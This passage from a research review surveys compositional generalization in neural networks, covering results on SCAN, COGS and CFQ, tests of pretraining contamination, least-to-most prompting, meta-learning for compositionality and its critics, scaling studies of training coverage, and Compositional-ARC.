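The COGS figures are far higher than the 35% of 2020, but they come from an easier format. Qiu and colleagues removed the numbered variables, so "Camila gave a cake to Emma" becomes `give ( agent = Camila , theme = cake , recipient = Emma )`. The original format lowered scores in every comparison they made. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites similar evidence from smaller models. In the original format, these reached about 90% on lexical cases and 0% on structural cases, compared with over 95% and 10% in the simplified one.

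Making fine-tuned T5 more than 180 times larger raised its COGS score by only 1.1 points. The overall score understates progress on the structural items, though. Lexical items can contribute at most 85.7 percentage points to the overall score, so T5-small must have solved at least 21% of the structural items and PaLM-62B at least 55%. Nested prepositional phrases remained among the hardest items.

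Fine-tuned models' scores mostly stayed flat as model size increased. The models had little room to improve on ordinary test items, but they had plenty on held-out items, where other researchers had raised scores with extra training data. To explain the flat scores, Qiu and colleagues examined errors on two further datasets, one of geography questions and one of calendar requests. Larger fine-tuned models were often worse at recombining what they had learned. When asked to schedule a meeting "with my team", T5-small correctly looked up the team and invited its members, while T5-11B created an event titled "Team Meeting", which resembles the simple calendar requests that dominated its training. On one split of the geography questions, 72% of T5-11B's errors contained a three-symbol sequence that was more common in training than the correct one.

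Prompt tuning showed less of this tendency and gained more from scale. On CFQ, it scored zero with T5-small but slightly beat fine-tuning with T5-11B. Leaving the pretrained weights unchanged may give a model fewer ways to learn the quirks of its training set.

CFQ is the exception to the flat curves, and Qiu and colleagues do not establish why. More than 60% of the errors on CFQ involved a missing clause. Perhaps stronger models are better at keeping track of a long query, but nobody has shown this. The improvement is also not steady. T5's average peaked at 39.4% with 3 billion weights and fell to 36.7% with 11 billion, but Qiu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few points mean little.

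The amount of task data matters too. Cutting the CFQ training set from about 96,000 questions to 1,000 sharply lowered fine-tuned scores on both random and MCD splits. With only 1,000 questions, larger T5 models did worse than smaller ones on the random split, even though they now had room to improve there. But when Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2021) varied the training-set size on a family of larger CFQ-style datasets, with compute held fixed, compositional generalization remained a challenge at every size.

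In-context learning improved with every increase in model size, but the compositional gap on CFQ grew. From PaLM-8B to PaLM-540B, accuracy rose by about 40 points on the random split but only about 7 on the MCD splits, which test new combinations of familiar elements.

This comparison puts in-context learning at a disadvantage, because a prompt had room for only about 12 to 15 CFQ examples. A search program chose the examples most similar to the test question. When Qiu and colleagues let the program use the correct answer to choose them, PaLM-540B's CFQ score rose from 8.4% to 22.4%. But symbols missing from the prompt cannot explain most of the failures. In one development test, the prompt contained every symbol the answer needed for about 77% of the questions, and the model got only about one in ten of those right.

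### Had the models met the held-out words before?

The main objection to all these results is that the pretraining text may already contain the combinations being tested. A large part of the web surely includes sentences in which someone saw, fed or liked a hedgehog, so a model pretrained on it has been trained on "hedgehog" as an object even if the fine-tuning data never uses the word that way.

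Researchers have tested this by replacing the held-out words with made-up ones, such as "bahufowu", that do not occur in T5's pretraining text. T5-base's COGS score fell from 83% to between 64% and 69%. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended the experiment and again found that pretrained models' scores dropped sharply when the words changed, while the scores of models without pretraining did not.

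The drop shows that earlier scores were too high, but it is weaker evidence that the models cannot compose. The experiment also tested made-up words in the kinds of position they had occupied in training. T5-base scored 70–78% in those familiar positions and 74–80% in the held-out ones. If its earlier scores had depended on memorized examples of the held-out combinations, it should have scored lower in the held-out positions. It seems more likely that T5 handles unfamiliar words less well in every position.

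A harsher control replaces each held-out word with a brand-new symbol that has no pretrained representation. Now T5-base scored 32% at best, and only 6% when the symbols started from other initial values. Position also mattered a great deal. In the best condition the model was right 79% of the time when a new symbol stood in a familiar role, and 37% of the time when it stood in a held-out one. The smaller T5-small scored 75% on this test without any pretraining and 28% after its full pretraining. (The decline was not smooth, since a version with a modest amount of pretraining scored 79%.)

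A system that applies rules to variables should perform equally well however "hedgehog" is represented, provided it has learned the word's meaning. T5 learned every introductory example perfectly, but its performance still depended heavily on the representation. This is good evidence that its success with held-out words does not come from such rules. It is less clear that failing the test should count against T5, because people never meet a word without sound or spelling. The made-up words are closer to those psychologists use with children.

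Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) conclude in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* that tests such as SCAN and COGS suit pretrained models poorly. The splits are designed for models trained from scratch, and their simple English probably resembles text in a pretrained model's training data. The datasets have also been public for years, so newer models may have trained on the test items.

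Dhar and colleagues instead asked models about phrases, for example whether a trench coat is a coat and whether a turncoat is one. Larger models were not consistently better. On the coat questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored 77% with 2 billion weights but 45% with 9 billion. These results also need caution, because several models received exactly the same score on another of the tests, which suggests that they each gave the same answer to every question. The models' internal states contained information about how the phrases combine, which simple classifiers could recover, so a wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the information was missing.

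Prior exposure cannot be the only thing that matters. Any model pretrained on the web has read thousands of sentences structured like "The cake on the table burned", but pretrained seq2seq models failed on this structure in Yao and Koller's tests. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts, in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, compare a COGS task on which models generally succeed with one on which, they report, no present-day model makes any progress. They argue that the difference reflects deep properties of the tasks. If so, further scaling of the same kind may not help much.

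### Splitting a problem into familiar steps

In 2022 a different use of large models changed the picture on SCAN. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had the model break a command into simpler ones, solve the simplest, and use each answer in the next step. Take "jump around left thrice", which defeated the LSTM:

1. The model lists the simpler commands: "jump left", "jump around left", "jump around left thrice".
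2. It translates "jump left" as LTURN JUMP.
3. With that answer in the prompt, it translates "jump around left" as LTURN JUMP four times over.
4. With both answers in the prompt, it repeats the eight actions three times, for 24 in all.

An OpenAI model reached at least 99% on every SCAN split, including the length split, when it worked through each problem in steps that were each only a little harder than the last. Its prompt included 14 worked examples of translation. The same model scored 16% when the prompt only showed it how to write out its reasoning before answering. The weights were identical, so the difference is due to the prompting procedure.

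However, people designed that procedure using their knowledge of SCAN's grammar. They decided how to split commands and chose examples that illustrate the grammar's rules. The original experiment tested whether a network would discover those rules from thousands of commands. Least-to-most prompting shows that a large model can reliably apply rules that someone has laid out, which the networks of 2018 could not do, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can discover them.

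CFQ needed a more elaborate prompting method, because its language is too varied for one fixed set of examples. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to analyse the grammar of each question, used the analysis to select relevant examples, and then had the model build the query piece by piece. The method averaged 95% on the MCD splits with a pool of examples equal to 1% of the usual training data. PaLM-540B had scored 8.4% with examples chosen by similarity. The two results come from different models, but the gap is so wide that 8.4% is unlikely to be the limit of what a large model can do.

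Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied whether a model can learn to do the splitting itself. They used a harness, a program that surrounds a language model and controls what it reads, to keep a long document outside the prompt. The model writes code that inspects the document and passes short pieces to further calls of the model, so each call receives a familiar kind of input even when the whole task is new. They trained a 30-billion-weight model by rewarding correct answers on short tasks, then tested it on longer ones, measuring length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

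| Task set | Training length | Test length | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 32,000–64,000 tokens | 2–4 million | 64 times |
| Ada-LEval | 8,000 | 128,000 | 16 times |
| LongBenchPro | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8 times |
| OOLONG | 32,000 | 256,000 | 8 times |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 8,000 | 32,000 | 4 times |
| GraphWalks | up to 128,000 | 256,000–1 million | 2–8 times |

With the harness, performance on the long tasks rose closely with performance on the short ones. Without it, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. These are long-document tasks, not SCAN, COGS or CFQ, and a longer document is only one kind of novelty. Still, the model learned a way of splitting the task that nobody had written into its prompt.

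Training on short tasks did not always produce a good strategy. On eight harder sets of tasks, it raised a 27-billion-parameter model's average score only from 46.1% to 48.5%. Zhang and colleagues reached 58.5% with practice problems built around strategies that a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had proposed after studying each set of tasks.

They also chained tasks together. From the harder sets they picked 87 tasks that the trained model solved 97.5% of the time, and gave it four in a row, with each correct answer unlocking the next task. If success on one task did not affect the others, the model should have completed about 90% of the chains, but it completed 55.2%. Part of the shortfall may reflect the choice of tasks, since the researchers picked ones the model did well on. But much of it disappeared when they trained the model to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of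 itself, which raised the completion rate to 77.5%. Suggesting this strategy in the prompt, without the training, lowered the rate from 55.2% to 47.2%.

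## Meta-learning, training coverage and the renewed dispute, 2023 to 2026

In 2018 Lake and Baroni suggested that networks might learn to compose if they trained on many small environments with similar rules. They tested the idea in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023) and announced that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Their network is an ordinary Transformer with about 1.4 million weights, far smaller than the smallest T5. The approach scales only the number and variety of training tasks.

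They call the method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). The network trains on 100,000 episodes, each a tiny artificial language with its own rules. In each episode, it receives study examples and a query, and must produce the answer. A word may stand for a colour in one episode and for "repeat three times" in another, so memorizing word meanings doesn't help. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network must infer each new language from the study examples.

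### One episode, worked through

These are some of the study examples for the language that Lake and Baroni used in their main test, with one possible assignment of words and colours:

- `dax` → RED
- `wif` → GREEN
- `lug` → BLUE
- `zup` → YELLOW
- `dax fep` → RED RED RED
- `wif blicket dax` → GREEN RED GREEN
- `dax kiki lug` → BLUE RED
- `wif blicket dax kiki lug` → BLUE GREEN RED GREEN

The word "zup" has the role that "jump" had in SCAN, since it occurs only by itself. Now take the query `dax blicket zup kiki zup fep`:

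1. "Fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "zup fep" gives YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW.
2. "Blicket" puts the first word on both sides of the second, so "dax blicket zup" gives RED YELLOW RED.
3. "Kiki" swaps what stands on either side of it, and the last study example shows that it applies after the other two. The answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED.

Lake and Baroni gave this kind of task to people, which they had not done in 2018. They recruited 30 participants online and excluded five who failed attention checks. The other 25 saw 14 study examples, which stayed on the screen, and answered ten queries. They got 80.7% right, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any in the study examples. In 24.4% of their errors, they translated each word into exactly one circle, as if "fep" were another colour. Another common mistake was to keep the colours in the order of the words when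 "kiki" required a swap.

The best of ten training runs produced a network that answered all ten queries correctly when it gave its most probable response. The same architecture trained only on the 14 study examples, without the other episodes, scored 0% in every run. When Lake and Baroni instead sampled from the network's possible responses, it was right 82.4% of the time and made the same kinds of error as people. They had trained this version to give a human-like wrong answer in 20% of cases, a figure they took from the human results, which makes the match less impressive. It is better evidence of similarity that roughly the same queries were hard for the network and for people (a correlation of 0.79, though over only ten queries). A symbolic model with the correct rules and the same human biases predicted people's answers equally well.

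### SCAN and COGS again

Lake and Baroni made new episodes for SCAN and COGS by shuffling the words within a class, so "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next. The method had excellent results on held-out words but failed completely on longer outputs and new structures.

| Test | Error without meta-learning | Error with MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, add-jump | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" held out | 51.13% | 0.04% |
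| SCAN, "opposite right" held out | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, 18 lexical cases | 6.08% | 0.87% |
| SCAN, length split | not given | 100% |
| COGS, 3 structural cases | not given | 100% |

The shuffling changes what the add-jump score means. When "walk" and "jump" trade places, the training command "walk twice" becomes "jump twice", so the network does practise "jump" in composed commands, only with other meanings. In Marcus's terms, the shuffling moves "jump" inside the training space of "twice". By choosing which words to shuffle with one another, Lake and Baroni also in effect showed the network that "jump" belongs with "walk", which the 2018 LSTM had failed to learn. The network still had to infer from the study examples which action goes with which word.

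They acknowledge that the method does not let a standard network handle new kinds of episodes. It works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the query is unlike that episode's study examples.

### What the critics found

The perfect score was measured on ten queries. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, kept the same study examples and tested the version of the network trained only on correct answers on 100 other queries from the same language. It answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment of words to colours and 25 under no assignment.

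One of the difficult queries has the form of the example above. The network solved it for 46% of the assignments. Lake suggested in correspondence that the order of the study examples might be the cause, and when the critics shuffled them, the figure rose to 64%. (Accepting a second reading of the query as well raises these figures to 70% and 86%.) Accuracy also depended on the colours, which it should not for a system that applies "blicket" to whatever stands next to it. In the original order, the network was right 62% of the time when the held-out word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow.

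Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that the network handles a nearly identical query, `zup blicket zup kiki zup fep`. The contrast is a little unfair, because the answer to that query is six yellow circles in either argument order, so a network can get it right while mixing up the arguments. For the same reason, Lake and Baroni's success on this query is weaker evidence than it seemed.

The failures outside the training range are more serious. Every rule in the training episodes produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn "repeat three times" from examples, but not "repeat nine times" or "repeat once". A lack of memory cannot explain this, because repeating once requires less memory than repeating three times. The critics then trained new networks on episodes that left out rules with outputs of length four. These networks could not reliably learn to repeat something four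 times, even though their training included rules with shorter and longer outputs. Nobody has tested people on this, but it is very hard to believe that they would fail to learn it.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, re-examined Lake and Baroni's 200 validation episodes. Apart from the functions' names, 179 of them use the same set of three operations as some training episode. So the network might have stored these sets and learned only to match names to them. The researchers also ran each query ten times, and on the three worst episodes the network got 41%, 52% and 54% right. In the worst one, it kept treating a word for "twice" as "thrice". The only study example with that word also contained the word for "thrice", but the other examples left no doubt about the latter word's meaning.

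These scores are the lowest of 200, and Woydt and colleagues do not give an average. The name of the file they ran suggests that they used the version of the network trained to make human-like mistakes. However, confusing "twice" with "thrice" was not one of the mistakes it was taught, so the training does not account for that error.

### Does success within the family count?

Goodale and Mascarenhas also raise an objection that no test score could answer. They read Fodor and Pylyshyn as asking for an explanation of why minds are systematic, and argue that Lake and Baroni demonstrate only systematic behaviour.

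This is a correct reading of the 1988 argument, but it doesn't seem to settle the matter. If ordinary training reliably produced systematic networks, the training would be at least part of an explanation, and Woydt and colleagues accept that a method with this result would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main point. MLC's networks are not reliable enough to meet that condition. Their success on new languages within the family is evidence against the old claim that a standard network cannot use a word in a combination it has not seen. But it doesn't show that the network has learned "repeat *x* *n* times", because a learner with that rule would handle nine repetitions as well as eight.

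Lake later came close to conceding the factual point, but disputed what follows from it. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) argue that researchers underestimated networks because they never trained them on the skill they wanted. They accept that networks trained by meta-learning are still weak outside their training distribution, and suggest that larger models and more varied problems might remedy this. They also think that ordinary language-model training gives networks some practice at the skill by accident, for example when a text introduces a new term and then uses it in a new combination a few lines later.

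The same may be true of people. Participants in the 2023 experiment had no training episodes, but they had years of childhood experience. Irie and Lake cite studies in which pre-school children, but not infants, seem to work out how two visual functions combine. That would fit a skill that grows with practice, but also simple maturation. Nobody has yet meta-trained a network on anything like a child's experience, and language models are trained on trillions of words, whereas children need millions.

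### How much of the space must training cover?

If practice is what matters, one would like to know how much is enough. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied this with tasks that they could count. They start with a set of *M* modules, each a table of weights, and make a task by adding up to *K* of them together:

output = Ω · ReLU( Σ *z*ₖ Θₖ *x* )

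Here *x* is the input, Θₖ is a module, *z*ₖ is its strength, Ω is a fixed readout, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Choosing three of the 16 modules for each task gives 560 possible selections, not counting differences in strength. A feedforward network with no attention or other special design receives *x* and a description of the task and has to predict the output.

The researchers varied the size of the network from roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights and withheld up to 99.9% of the tasks from training. Networks did better on the withheld tasks when they were larger or trained on more tasks. The number of training tasks needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. This is the clearest case in the literature of scale closing a compositional gap. But the scoring is more lenient than exact match, because the outputs are numbers and a fit of 0.95 (where 1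 is perfect) counts as success.

Generalization also depends on which tasks the network trains on. Every module has to appear somewhere in training, and no group of modules may be kept separate from the rest. Redhardt and colleagues prove that if modules 1 to 8 never appear together with modules 9 to 16, the training data fit more than one solution, so the network cannot learn from them how the two groups combine. SCAN's add-jump split breaks a similar condition, because "jump" appears in training only on its own. Generalization also suffered when some modules appeared only rarely.

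Redhardt and colleagues also trained a linear decoder, which can only take weighted sums, to recover the modules of a withheld task from the activity of a network's hidden units. When the task was described only by examples, the decoder could recover nothing from the examples directly, but it recovered the modules from the third hidden layer with a fit of 0.90. The network had evidently computed the modules from the examples. Across networks, more accurate decoding was associated with better generalization. In networks that failed to generalize, the deeper layers lacked this information even when the input explicitly listed the modules.

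A second study, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging about the effect of size. It used a task with two randomly filled lookup tables. The first table turns symbols *x*₁ and *x*₂ into a hidden symbol *b*, and the second turns *b* and *x*₃ into the answer. A learner never sees *b*, so it can only learn that two pairs, say AB and CD, are interchangeable from training items in which they repeatedly give the same answer with the same third symbol. An item is covered if swapping interchangeable pairs connects it to a training item.

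With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples were enough to connect every test item through at least one shared context. The GPT-2 models that Chang and colleagues trained from scratch needed about 20,000. For a learner that wants *k* shared contexts before it trusts a swap, they prove that the number of examples required grows with the number of symbols *n* roughly as

*N* ≈ *n*ᶜ, with *c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*

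For *k* = 2 this gives an exponent of 2.25. They measured 2.13 with 68 million weights, 2.26 with 96 million and 2.28 with 1.5 billion. At 2.26, doubling the number of symbols makes the network need 4.8 times as many examples, and a model some 20 times larger gets no relief from that growth. (A larger model could still need fewer examples for any one task, since the exponent measures only how fast the requirement rises.)

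The models generalized less well when *x*₂ also fed directly into the second table. AB and CD are then no longer interchangeable even if they lead to the same *b*. The models failed to generalize fully even when the training set contained nearly all possible combinations, and increasing their size to 1.5 billion parameters did not help much. Training them to write down *b* before the answer reduced the data they needed but did not remove the problem.

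The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Chang and colleagues deliberately filled their tables at random, so there is no general rule from which a network or a person could infer a missing entry. Redhardt and colleagues' modules always combine by addition, which a network can learn once and reuse. More weights helped when the tasks shared a procedure of that kind and the training data revealed it. Natural language surely contains both kinds of problem, in unknown proportions.

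### A small practised model against large general ones

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) directly compared practice with model size. Its puzzles use coloured shapes on a 10-by-10 grid. In one puzzle, an object's shape might mean that it rotates, its colour that it moves right, and a neighbouring object that it grows to the left. The model gets 12 examples in which one or two of these rules apply, and must then produce the result when all three apply. In an easier version, it gets three examples of the full combination.

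| Model | Full combination shown | Only single rules and pairs shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low setting | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| 8-billion-weight specialist in grid puzzles | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same specialist, trained further on the test puzzles' examples | not tested | 78.2% |
| MLC model with 5.7 million weights | 99.9% | 78.3% |

The small model averaged 86.7% over four splits of the data, but it had trained on more than 80,000 puzzles in exactly this format, and the general models had trained on none. GPT-4o often had trouble even when it was shown the full combination, so part of its low score must come from the format. The small model's improvement from 0.7% to 78.2% is more informative, because its number of weights stayed the same and the only change was training on the examples that came with the test puzzles.

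The small model's performance also depended on coverage. Its average fell from 86.7% to 21.0% when Mondorf and colleagues removed the examples with two rules. The model generalized much better from pairs of rules to triples than from single rules to triples, whereas a learner with a fully general method for combining rules would not need the pairs.

### Whose argument do these networks support?

Marcus had doubted that ordinary training would lead a network to operations over variables. There is now evidence that it often finds something of the kind. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) covers feedforward networks, recurrent networks and Transformers trained on artificial sequence tasks, as well as large language models. In all of them, a tensor product representation describes the internal activity well. Paul Smolensky proposed this scheme in the 1980s as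 an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It represents a structure as a sum of parts, each multiplied by its role:

"John loves Mary" ≈ John ⊗ lover + Mary ⊗ loved

The sign ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. "Mary loves John" uses the same four ingredients with the roles exchanged, so a network that stores one sentence this way has the ingredients to represent the other. The researchers also altered the representations, and the networks' behaviour changed as expected, which is evidence that the networks use them. A linear decoder cannot provide this evidence because it may pick up information that the network never uses.

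This partly meets the criterion Marcus set in 1998, that the network's intermediate states should map onto those of a symbolic procedure. It supports his view that structure matters, but counts against his doubts about training. It gives less support to the idea that structure guarantees consistency, because a network can fit the formula closely and still make errors. Goodale and Mascarenhas would still ask why such a network had to turn out this way.

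Tools and search make it even harder to decide whether symbols or trained networks deserve the credit. When a language model writes a program and a computer runs it, as in Zhang and colleagues' harness, the computer applies operations to variables. That can be counted in favor of symbols, although a trained network chooses which program to write without being given rules for that choice. Search seems to add little without the right training. The grid-puzzle specialist scored 0.7% even though it already searched through many candidate answers.

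### Did low scores predict a ceiling?

The general models in the Compositional-ARC comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, and their scores shouldn't be taken as a limit. Scores on reasoning tests can rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, which is made up of interactive environments. When it appeared, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

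So a score near zero did not show a limit on what such systems could do. The rise is much harder to interpret as evidence about compositional generalization, because the public does not know what GPT-6.2 Astra trained on or how closely its practice problems resembled the test. The later model also differs from the earlier ones in more than size, and the setup alone made a 30-point difference. Measuring a compositional gap requires knowing which combinations the model has already practised, as Lake and Baroni knew for every command in SCAN.
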